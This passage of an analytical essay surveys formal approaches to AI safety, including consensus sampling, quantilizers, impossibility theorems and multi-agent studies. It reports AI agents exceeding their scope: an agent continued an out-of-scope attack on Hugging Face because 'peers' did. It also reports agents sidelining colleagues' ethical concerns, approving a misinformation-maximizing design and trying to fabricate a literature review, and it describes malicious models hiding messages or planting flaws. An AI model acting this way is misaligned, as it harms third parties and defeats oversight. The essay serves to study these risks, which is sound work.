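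Differentially private training can satisfy the definition if no protected work has contributed to more than one item in the training data. Cohen calls such a dataset *golden*. Excluding a work then removes at most one record, and everything the user does with the model is further processing. If the dataset gives access to *N* protected works, the guarantee is approximately

κ = e^ε · *N* · β

plus a term for δ. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, κ is about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying therefore needs a β of about three in a billion. (Cohen gives one in a million, but at that value his formula puts the limit on her risk at about 30, which excludes nothing.) He conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion. The toast is therefore just within reach, but a novelist who wants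 a risk of one in a billion would have to write without the model.

Cohen considers it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch, although tens of thousands of items for fine-tuning seem feasible. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore suggests a rule that a court could apply without knowing β, under which the company that provides the model pays for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the model's training data.

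### Agreement among several models

An AI model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or plant a security flaw in a long program, and researchers have proved that no efficient inspection of the output will reliably detect either. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses this problem by comparing several models, some of which may be malicious. Its benchmark is the safest *s* models in the group, and nobody needs to know which ones those are.

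The algorithm picks a model at random and takes one answer from it. It then calculates how likely each model in the group was to give that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest figures divided by the average of them all. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after *R* failed rounds it abstains. Here is one round with three models, two of them safe:

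| | Ordinary answer | Answer with a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | one in a billion |
| Model 2 | 12% | one in a billion |
| Model 3 (malicious) | 8% | 30% |
| Average of the two lowest | 9% | one in a billion |
| Average of all three | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of acceptance | 90% | one in 100 million |

The chance that a round produces a particular answer is the average of all the models' probabilities for that answer, multiplied by the chance that it is accepted. This equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the *s* safe models. Over *R* rounds, the chance is at most *R* times as large. So for any kind of harm, the algorithm's risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models, whatever the others do. With ten rounds, the chance of the flawed answer is at most one in 100 million.

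Malicious models can therefore only influence which of *R* answers from safe models the algorithm returns, or whether it abstains. This limits the information they can hide in one response to log₂(*R* + 1) bits, which is two bits when *R* is 3. Repeated responses can leak more, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

Abstaining also defeats Cohen's attack with the summary. With two models and *s* = 1, the algorithm uses the lower of the two models' probabilities for each answer, as Vyas and colleagues do, but doesn't rescale them to total 100%. The algorithm would almost always abstain, because only one answer has any chance of acceptance and that chance is tiny.

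### When the models don't overlap

How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models *overlap*. Overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each answer. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same answer. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9^*R*. This limit is 35% after ten rounds and 0.5% after 50, but with 50 rounds the risk can be up to 50 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on theirs in both worst-case risk and abstention.

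Two harmless language models may hardly overlap when they write long texts, because small differences in style, such as punctuation, can accumulate. Short answers are easier, especially yes-or-no answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest training models to stay close to a small, trusted one, or having large models give hints to a small model that writes the answer. They leave most of this to future research.

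In the image experiment, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. The algorithm returned none in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few trials, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The two honest sources were the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the outputs of honest models from different developers would overlap.

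The method also assumes that enough models are safe for the given prompt. It can stop a backdoor planted in a minority of the models, but it offers little protection against a *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets past a model's safety training) that works on most of them.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, *Reliable Consensus Sampling*. It records acceptance probabilities after failed rounds, uses them to identify models unsafe for a particular task, and excludes these models from the group's decisions. This may help when a few models differ from the rest, but presumably not when most share a flaw.

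### Writing a specification instead

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), sets out a different approach, in which people state explicitly what counts as safe. The approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an insulin pump, the specification might limit the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to one in a million per year, and the world model would describe how a patient's body responds to insulin.

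A specification has a clear advantage over a reference. If doctors cause dangerously low blood sugar in one patient in 100, a guarantee of staying within a factor of their behaviour is weak, while a specification can set a much stricter limit. Anyone who disagrees with that limit can also read it and propose another. But the specification protects only against the harms it mentions, and the proof is only as reliable as the world model.

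*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives an example of what a world model can miss. An AI system helps a drug company optimize how two proteins bind, which seems harmless. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction, and the same work can be used to cause harm. A specification written beforehand wouldn't cover this. Using careful human chemists as the reference wouldn't help either, because they would have done the same work.

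### Who accepted the reference

In differential privacy, the reference is the publisher's own mechanism run without Alice's record, so nobody has to judge whether its outputs are good. A reference for an AI system's behaviour, however, has to be good enough that people would tolerate a multiple of the harm it causes.

Near access-freeness compares a model with a reference model trained without access to the copyrighted work. This reference has the best authority behind it, because courts and legislators, rather than engineers, had already decided that independent creation is lawful. Vyas and colleagues admit that it is an open question whether courts will extend this to a model that is merely close to one without access. The guarantee also depends on finding every copy and adaptation of the work in the training data, since the reference has had access to the work if it was trained on any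 of them.

The designers of a quantilizer choose whose behaviour to use as its baseline. A bank might choose its own traders, but the public would lose their savings in a crash without having been asked whether 100 times the traders' risk was acceptable. Even people who accept a risk from human traders may not accept the same risk from software.

Consensus sampling doesn't require people to certify any particular model, but they still need grounds for believing that at least *s* of the models are safe. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption "neither trivial nor inherently justified". The grounds would have to come from how developers train and test their models, which the algorithm doesn't address.

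People may also disagree about which reference to use. A system can satisfy two groups with different references if it gives only answers that both references would give reasonably often. If the references never give the same answer to a question, the system can satisfy both groups only by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues define abstaining as safe, which is reasonable when somebody wants a picture of a horse but not when a nurse needs the correct dose in an emergency.

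## Impossibility results about alignment

If two groups each accept only answers that the other rejects, no system can please both. Researchers have also proved less obvious limits on alignment, and the right response depends on what a theorem rules out. Some theorems show that several requirements conflict, as the fairness criteria do, so somebody has to decide which to relax. Others show that no procedure can check a property for every possible system, which is a reason to build systems that are easier to check. A theorem can also show that an absolute goal is impossible, as Dwork's did for Dalenius's goal, and people can then look for a weaker one.

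The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) sorts such results by how their proofs work and warns that some theorems are too specific to be of much use or rest on unstated assumptions. That warning still applies, since much recent work on alignment consists of preprints.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people rank the ways a chatbot could respond to a question about assisted dying.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
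|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse | Give facts | Give an opinion |
| Ben | Give facts | Give an opinion | Refuse |
| Cho | Give an opinion | Refuse | Give facts |

Ana and Cho would rather the chatbot refuse than give facts, Ana and Ben prefer facts to an opinion, and Ben and Cho prefer an opinion to a refusal. Whichever response the chatbot gives, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative, so majority voting gives no ranking of the responses.

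Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the only voting rules that meet two conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. The first condition is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher (the *Pareto* condition). The second is that the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*). The theorem assumes that there are at least three options, that people may rank them in any order, and that the rule must turn these rankings into a single group ranking. As *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes, the theorem led to a huge literature on what happens when the conditions are weaker.

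Many practical rules do not satisfy independence. In the *Borda count* with three options, each person gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. If three people rank refusal first, facts second and opinion third, and two others rank facts first, opinion second and refusal third, facts beat refusal by 7 points to 6. If those two others then move opinion to the bottom, refusal wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed whether they prefer refusal or facts.

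Developers of language models face the same problem when they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Developers usually fit the scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that people are more likely to choose the higher-scoring answer when the gap in scores is larger. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that this method ranks answers as the Borda count does. A developer who pools many people's comparisons this way is therefore using a voting rule, perhaps without having thought about it.

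In the preprint *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) recommends that developers disclose the rule they use, which seems sensible. Mishra also applies the economist Amartya Sen's theorem about personal rights. In Sen's example, two men have one copy of a racy novel. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man may decide about his own reading, the group must rank nobody reading above the prude reading, and the other man reading above nobody reading. But both men prefer the prude reading to the other man reading, so the group's preferences again form a circle.

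Neither theorem proves Mishra's conclusion that any system trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Both prove that a rule must fail for some sets of preferences, but a particular group of people may agree enough to avoid this failure. The preferences in Mishra's own example, about a political party, don't conflict in the way those in Sen's do. Sen's conflict also disappears if the developer ignores people's preferences about what a chatbot says to others, although that means overriding something both people want.

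### When a reward model reverses a unanimous vote

More surprisingly, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a peer-reviewed NeurIPS paper, that Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar methods can violate the Pareto condition. They assume that a reward model scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and that each person's ranking comes from a sum of this kind.

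A small example has two features, detail and warmth, both measured relative to answer D.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Rank for 60% of people | Rank for the other 40% | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1st | 4th | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2nd | 3rd | 0.31 |
| C | −0.001 | 0.001 | 3rd | 1st | −0.0001 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4th | 2nd | 0 |

Everyone prefers C to D. But the weights that best fit all the comparisons are about 0.2 for detail and 0.1 for warmth, so C scores lower than D. The two answers are so alike that reversing them barely worsens the fit, and it allows a better fit to the disagreements about A and B. The method also fails to return the majority's ranking (A, B, C, D), although other weights would have produced it.

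The mistake hardly matters here, because C and D are nearly identical. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies the Pareto condition and returns the majority's ranking whenever that ranking exists and the weights can produce it. If the reward model can assign any scores, Bradley–Terry respects unanimous preferences. The theorem therefore applies to one way of modelling preferences, and engineers can respond by changing the method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that produces fewer violations than the standard method with weighted features.

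### Principles that form a circle

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks that Arrow's theorem may not constrain AI systems. One reason is that Arrow's voters submit only rankings, so nobody can tell whether one voter's preference is stronger than another's. An AI system that could compare the strength of people's preferences could take it into account.

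Eckersley worries more about theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. These theorems matter for a system that allocates doctors' time or laboratory tests, because its decisions affect how long people live and whether they have children. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four principles that most people find attractive. Three of them justify the steps in this table, which uses invented welfare numbers.

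| Population | Compared with the previous one |
|---|---|
| 1. A million people at welfare 100 | |
| 2. A million people at 101, plus a vast number at 1 | No worse, because the original people gain and the added lives are worth living |
| 3. The same total number, all at 2 | At least as good, because it is equal and most people gain |
| 4. The same total number, all at 3 | Better, because everybody gains |

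Together, these steps make population 4 better than population 1. But the fourth principle is that some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If population 1 is such a population, it must be at least as good as population 4, which is a contradiction.

A system that ranks every outcome from best to worst must therefore violate at least one of the principles. Eckersley points out that learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't help, because the learned ranking must also violate at least one. Unlike the theorem of Ge and colleagues, this one is about what is good, so a better training method won't remove the conflict. It doesn't apply to a system whose decisions never affect who exists or how well they live. Arrhenius published a related theorem in a philosophy journal in 2000, while Eckersley's application to AI circulated as a preprint.

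### Helping one side of a conflict

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, a preprint, prove a conflict between requirements that developers of chatbots actually have. An attacker and a defender play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and an AI system gives advice. Three requirements cannot all hold:

- The advice always enables the defender to work out her best strategy.
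- In at least one game, the advice doesn't enable the attacker to work out his.
- The system can't tell the two apart, so both can read the advice.

The proof relies on the fact that anyone who knows the defender's best strategy in such a game can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, even though finding a best strategy from scratch can be hard. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve these equations and is at least as good at calculating as the defender.

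A company can meet any two of the requirements. It can drop the third by vetting its users, and AI companies have already restricted early access to some of their strongest models this way. It can also settle for advice that only partly helps the defender. In a related model, Mattsson and colleagues describe four equally likely situations. Announcing the situation guarantees a win for the defender in two of them and for the attacker in the other two. Without advice, each side wins half the time. If the system announces only the situations that favour the defender, she wins 75% of the time, compared with 50% if it announces all four.

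Most real conflicts are not games of this kind. Mattsson and colleagues chose such games because helpfulness and harm can be defined precisely in them, so the theorem depends on how they modelled the problem.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* describes a looser conflict, between people who use the word "alignment" differently. Someone who wants AI systems to do their tasks reliably, or to spread less misinformation, will want them to make fewer things up. Someone who fears that AI systems will take control from people may object to this change unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it also makes the systems more competent. Other researchers have cited the paper as showing that improving alignment in one sense can worsen it in another. The paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference as a position paper. It argues from examples and doesn't prove that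 any single system must fail to be aligned in one of these senses.

### Certifying every system

Even if people agreed on a definition of alignment, someone would still have to check whether a system satisfied it. A general procedure for this would take any system from a broad class and decide whether it has a stated property, such as never giving a dangerous answer to any input. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Agarwal (2026) argues that no such procedure can be all three of *sound* (it never certifies a misaligned system), *complete* (it never rejects an aligned one) and *tractable* (its running time stays manageable as systems grow).

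Part of the argument is about computation. For ordinary neural networks, checking even simple properties is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For systems that can run any computer program, Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Agarwal accepts that today's language models are not such systems, because they have limited memory and numerical precision, so only the result about ordinary networks applies to them.

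Agarwal states that result for every property that some systems have and others lack, which is too strong. For example, "the output for this one input is positive" is such a property, and anyone can check it by running the network once. The defensible claim is that some properties people care about are hard to check in the worst case.

The rest of the argument is about testing. Suppose a program reads a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above a threshold, and the program counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only for numbers between those thresholds. If no test uses such a number, a sound procedure has to reject both programs, even though the first is aligned. With nine tests, an unlucky choice of the alignment limit (0.05 in this example) can leave at least 5% of the possible thresholds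 aligned but uncertified, and with 999 tests at least 0.05%.

This is correct for a procedure that sees only the program's answers. But Agarwal's definition gives the procedure access to the whole system, and anyone who can read this program's code can see the threshold. The argument therefore applies only to testing from outside, and doesn't rule out a proof based on how a system works.

Agarwal also explains what existing verification tools can still do. Some are sound and complete for simple properties of small networks, but may take exponentially long. Others run quickly and never certify a bad network, but cover only a limited range of inputs and may reject good networks. The second kind may be enough for an engineer who needs a guarantee about one system in known conditions.

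Differential privacy gives a reason not to overinterpret such theorems. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is differentially private. This has done the field little harm, because engineers use mechanisms they can prove private, such as adding Laplace noise, and don't need to recognize every private program. Nobody designs a large language model around a proof of its behaviour, but private training shows that this isn't always necessary. The training procedure guarantees privacy whatever network results, though alignment has no comparable procedure yet.

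Other preprints make larger claims. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends Agarwal's three-way conflict to finite settings, again by showing that a general problem is hard in the worst case. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes five lines of proof as "an airtight case" that alignment is impossible, and claims that they still hold when a small amount of error is allowed. Proofs that checking every sufficiently complex system is intractable would not establish that alignment is impossible, because an aligned system can exist even if nobody has a fast way to recognize all aligned systems. Researchers have also proved that, for some models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

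### Asking for less

At least two lines of work on alignment have replaced an unreachable goal with a weaker one, as Dwork and McSherry did for privacy.

The post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarizes its author's two papers for AAAI 2026, a peer-reviewed conference. The first paper models alignment as people and AI systems exchanging judgments about a list of objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty, until they nearly agree. It proves lower bounds on the difficulty of reaching such agreement, even in the best case. One conclusion is that aligning a system with all human values is intractable. The second paper considers *corrigibility* instead, which roughly means that people can correct the system or switch it off. It shows that corrigibility belongs to a narrow set of objectives to which the lower bounds largely don't apply, and gives formal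 guarantees for it.

Of these results, this is the closest parallel to differential privacy, since it replaces an all-encompassing goal with a narrower one and proves something about that. The lower bounds depend on treating alignment as a process of reaching agreement, so they may not apply to other definitions. Corrigibility also leaves out a lot. For example, a corrigible system controlled by a dictator would accept the dictator's corrections, which would not protect anyone else.

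Eckersley's weaker goal does not require a complete ranking of outcomes, so the system may leave some comparisons undecided. In a circle like Arrhenius's, it has to leave at least two undecided, because settling three of the four comparisons would also settle the last one, against the remaining principle.

Alternatively, the system can assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of *n* principles, the minimum is 1/*n* instead of 25%. This bound is precise but much less useful than ε, because it shows how uncertain a system has to be but not what it should do. Eckersley suggests that a system uncertain which of two options is better could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better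 option, but admits that none of these is ideal. In a hospital, for example, doing nothing may be the worst option.

*Impossibility Results in AI* asserts that nobody can prove a system 100% safe, partly because we don't know the axioms of the physical world. This argument is about what proofs can cover and doesn't depend on any one theorem. Quantilizers and consensus sampling already offer weaker guarantees than perfect safety, since they only limit how much more harm a system does than a reference.

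### Whether alignment has a target

All of these theorems start from a definition of what the system should do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a November 2026 preprint by the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann, argues that human intentions and values don't provide such a definition. People have to decide what the target should be, find out what they want, and keep up as the target changes. AI systems may themselves change it. If years of living with AI agents make people more comfortable with agents acting on their own, behaviour that once seemed overbearing could start to count as aligned.

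Großmann points out that people face such choices even in narrow tasks. Researchers who removed gender stereotypes from language software wanted to break the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to judge which link was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning.

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling offered one reply in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. By Großmann's account, they accept that people's values differ, and they would let a fair process settle which principles AI should follow. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that people then have to define a fair process.

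People may find it easier to agree on a fair process for choosing an AI's principles than on the principles themselves. People who dislike a law often accept it because they accept the legislature that passed it. If the process combines people's rankings, Arrow's theorem applies and the process will have some flaw, but countries have long governed themselves with flawed voting rules. A fair process could also revise its principles as values change. Someone would still have to turn those principles into a condition that an engineer could check.

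*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* suggests the more modest question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. To answer it, people must at least say whose complaint they are addressing.

Großmann draws on Agarwal's theorems and similar results to claim that alignment is not solvable. Worst-case results like these do not rule out alignment in restricted settings. Großmann agrees that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but argues that the worst case is the right standard for anyone who promises a general guarantee. Rare failures also add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion.

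Both points are fair, and they don't conflict. None of these theorems prevents a manufacturer from getting a proof that one insulin pump never exceeds a certain dose. A company that releases a general-purpose agent can't list all the conditions the agent will meet, so it can't honestly offer a guarantee that covers them all. It could still offer guarantees about particular behaviours, as long as they hold when the agent interacts with other systems, where Großmann expects even aligned agents to fail.

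## Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Companies run AI agents for thousands of steps and increasingly have several work on the same project, so a guarantee about one action by one agent is of little use unless it implies something about many actions by many agents. In differential privacy, the ε values of separate releases add up to a bound on the total privacy loss. Fairness can be lost in combination, since competing adverts that are each fair can be unfair together. Alignment has no agreed definition to check in this way, but researchers have studied several narrower conditions that people might want an aligned system to meet.

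### One agent acting many times

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, which picks from the best tenth of its reference's actions, makes each action at most ten times as likely as the reference does. Suppose it acts *n* times, and the reference is a trusted person who would also have chosen one step at a time. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so

Pr[quantilizer takes *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ] ≤ (1/*q*)^*n* · Pr[reference takes *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ]

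After five actions the factor is 100,000. If the trusted person would follow some disastrous course one time in a million, the quantilizer could follow it up to one time in ten and stay within the bound. After six actions the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the risk of that course.

A quantilizer can reach this limit. Suppose a fraud takes five steps and a human trader would take each with probability 6.3%, so the trader would complete the fraud one time in a million. If every step is among the best tenth of actions, the quantilizer takes each with probability 63% and completes the fraud one time in ten. The risk of harm that needs only one bad step grows much more slowly. If the trader's chance of crashing the market is at most one in a million at each step, whatever happened before, the quantilizer's chance over five steps is at most 50 in a million.

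Taking logarithms turns the factors into a sum, as in basic composition, with each action adding ln 10, or about 2.3. The designer can therefore set a budget for the total, but more actions leave less of it for each one. To keep the total factor at ten over five actions, *q* has to be 0.63 for each action. Over 100 actions it has to be 0.977, so the agent can rule out only about the worst 2% of actions at each step.

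Advanced composition doesn't help either, because it relies on losses partly cancelling. Every action a quantilizer takes is 1/*q* times as likely as under the reference (apart from any action on the edge of the best tenth), so its losses don't cancel.

The designer could instead quantilize once, over complete plans, so that the factor of ten applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, develops a variant that chooses a whole *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, and shows that the policy needs to consider only the current situation. But picking from the best tenth of plans is far less selective than picking from the best tenth of actions five times in a row, so the agent loses much of the performance that was the reason for using it.

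### Answers that are harmless separately

Many AI companies check a model's answers one at a time. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare this to the old practice of deleting names from records, because a set of acceptable answers can add up to knowledge that the company meant to withhold. They therefore measure what an observer ends up believing. If the observer's belief in a forbidden answer rises from *p* to *p′*, the leakage is

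*p′* · log(*p′*/*p*)

The definition includes the first factor because a rise from 10% to 90% matters more than a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold. If there are several forbidden answers, the definition adds their leakages together. If the model's responses are random, it takes the average. Taking the average makes it weaker than differential privacy, which limits every output.

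Let ε now be the most that a single answer can leak on average, whatever the question and whoever in a stated collection of observers is asking. Glukhov and colleagues give this bound for *k* answers:

total leakage ≤ *k*ε + *D*

*D* measures how much the answers depend on one another when the fact the observer wants to know is held fixed. In Dwork and Naor's hospital example, the tip and the published answer revealed Bob's diagnosis only in combination, so *k*ε would be zero and all the leakage would be in *D*. Glukhov and colleagues point out that *D* is zero if every answer follows from a single fixed truth. A company can't assume this of a language model, whose output is partly random.

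The choice of observers matters too. Suppose a bank's assistant must not reveal which of four companies a client plans to buy. Two of its answers each narrow the list to two companies, and only one company is on both lists. A reader who gave that company a 25% chance gives it 50% after either answer alone, a leakage of half a bit. After both answers he is certain, and the leakage is two bits. If the bank calculated ε for this reader only, the one-bit bound would be too low. The bank has to allow for a reader who has already narrowed the list to two companies and learns a full bit from one answer. The theorem as stated accepts any collection of observers, which seems too broad.

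To enforce a limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomized response. The system gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. Suppose an unrestricted answer can leak one bit, the company will tolerate half a bit in total, and *D* is zero. Then *t* must be 0.05 for ten questions and 0.005 for 100. In both cases, a user gets an average of half a real answer across all the questions. Innocent users lose as much as malicious ones wherever the system applies this rule.

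A more sophisticated mechanism can do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every mechanism. An innocent user can learn at most ε plus an allowance from an answer, and the allowance depends largely on how far her question is from the forbidden one. A doctor treating a poisoning needs many of the same facts as a poisoner, so her allowance may be small. Someone also has to list the forbidden knowledge first, which differential privacy doesn't require.

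### A consultancy staffed by agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. Most of them work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published constitution. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to an organization of agents running on the same model.

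Ten of the tasks were consultancy projects based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalized. One was to advise a regional bank on how to increase its profits and market presence, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending that led to a $355 million settlement. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a proposal. The single agent had to simulate such a discussion by itself. A language model then graded each proposal for business value and against eight criteria drawn from the constitution, such as non-discrimination.

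The other two tasks were to write software, which the researchers graded by running it. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows the organization's average score minus the single agent's for two versions of Claude.

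| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the organizations served the business goal better and behaved worse in all three settings. Single agents refused consultancy tasks more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but Shen and colleagues calculate that this explains only about 22% of the consultancy gap. They also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. The average ethics rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organizations, a smaller gap than the language model's 0.85 and 0.42 but still a large one. (The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists.)

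The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and an agent asked only for financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was lawful or kind. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Review didn't reliably help in the software team. In one run, an agent approved a plan that maximized misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

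Changing how the consultancy was organized made little difference across 90 sampled versions, but changing the model made a large difference. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings and was unchanged in the third. Sonnet 4 had gaps like those of Opus 4.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Mini showed no general gap. The lack of a gap is weak evidence in their favor, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-Mini agents struggled to send emails in the right format.

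Dividing the work can also improve a group's conduct. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that human institutions don't assume their members are reliable, and applies the same thinking to AI by giving the agents that check work different information from those that produce it. Asked for a literature review that was impossible to complete, its system first tried to fabricate one, then over five rounds moved towards refusing and proposing alternatives. This is one case, but it suggests that the result depends on which information the designer withholds and from whom.

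### Majorities and speaking order

Agents can also change one another's positions without dividing any work. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups, typically of 50 identical agents, choosing between two positions, such as mandatory and voluntary voting. At each step one agent saw a list of the others' choices and chose again. For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of positions they tried, the probability of choosing the first position closely followed the formula

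*P* = ½ · (1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)])

Here *m* is the share of agents holding the first position minus the share holding the second, *β* is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own leaning. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

When *β* = 2 and the leaning *h* is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first position 60% of the time. But if only 5% of the group hold that position, an agent picks it 4% of the time, so the group stays stuck on the position its members lean against. With a stronger leaning of *h* = 0.5, an agent would pick the first position 17% of the time when 5% of the group hold it, and the position would spread until it dominated. At this *β*, a group can get stuck this way only if the leaning is below about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues found that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60%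 with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5-Mini.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, put agents on a grid where each saw only its four nearest neighbours' yes-or-no answers, and found that the models' own bias far outweighed the neighbours' influence. The prompt gave agents no reasons for either position and didn't remind them of their own earlier choice, so they had little to go on except the majority. "Aligned" here means only that an agent follows its default leaning, and the pairs of positions include cats versus dogs.

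Conformity may also have played a part in a real incident. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, one of them noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes the remark from an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The remark doesn't show whether the agent would have stopped if it had been working alone.

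The order in which agents speak can matter as well. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications in turn. Their prompts made them a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each saw what the earlier ones had written, and the last made the decision. Only the order changed:

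| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

With the larger models, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time, so whichever role spoke first largely decided the application. When the agents judged each case separately and a fifth agent combined their views, the order no longer mattered. But with the smallest model, that fifth agent approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. A lender that approved nearly everyone would come close to demographic parity while barely assessing applicants' credit.

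The paper's own figures contradict the claim in its full title that safety and fairness do not depend on model scale. The range fell from 59 points to 22 with the larger Llama model, whose combined judgments still distinguished between good and bad credit. The four roles also had different priorities by design, so Bajaj and colleagues were partly measuring whose priorities prevailed.

### Competing adverts or a spent budget

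Gerrit Großmann concludes from these studies, apart from De Nobili's and *Artificial Organisations*, that alignment does not compose. He argues that if a group needs a separate test, the guarantee for its members hasn't carried over to the group, and that the same problem returns when the group deals with people and institutions. But he concedes that the studies use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

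That concession weakens the claim considerably. Dwork and Ilvento showed that fairness doesn't compose by starting with advertisers that provably met the definition. By contrast, an agent that drops its position whenever it sees a majority against it has that weakness before it joins any group, and an agent that stops emailing colleagues who raise ethical concerns is already behaving badly. The studies are good evidence that testing agents individually misses such faults, but they don't show whether agents without those faults would form a well-behaved group.

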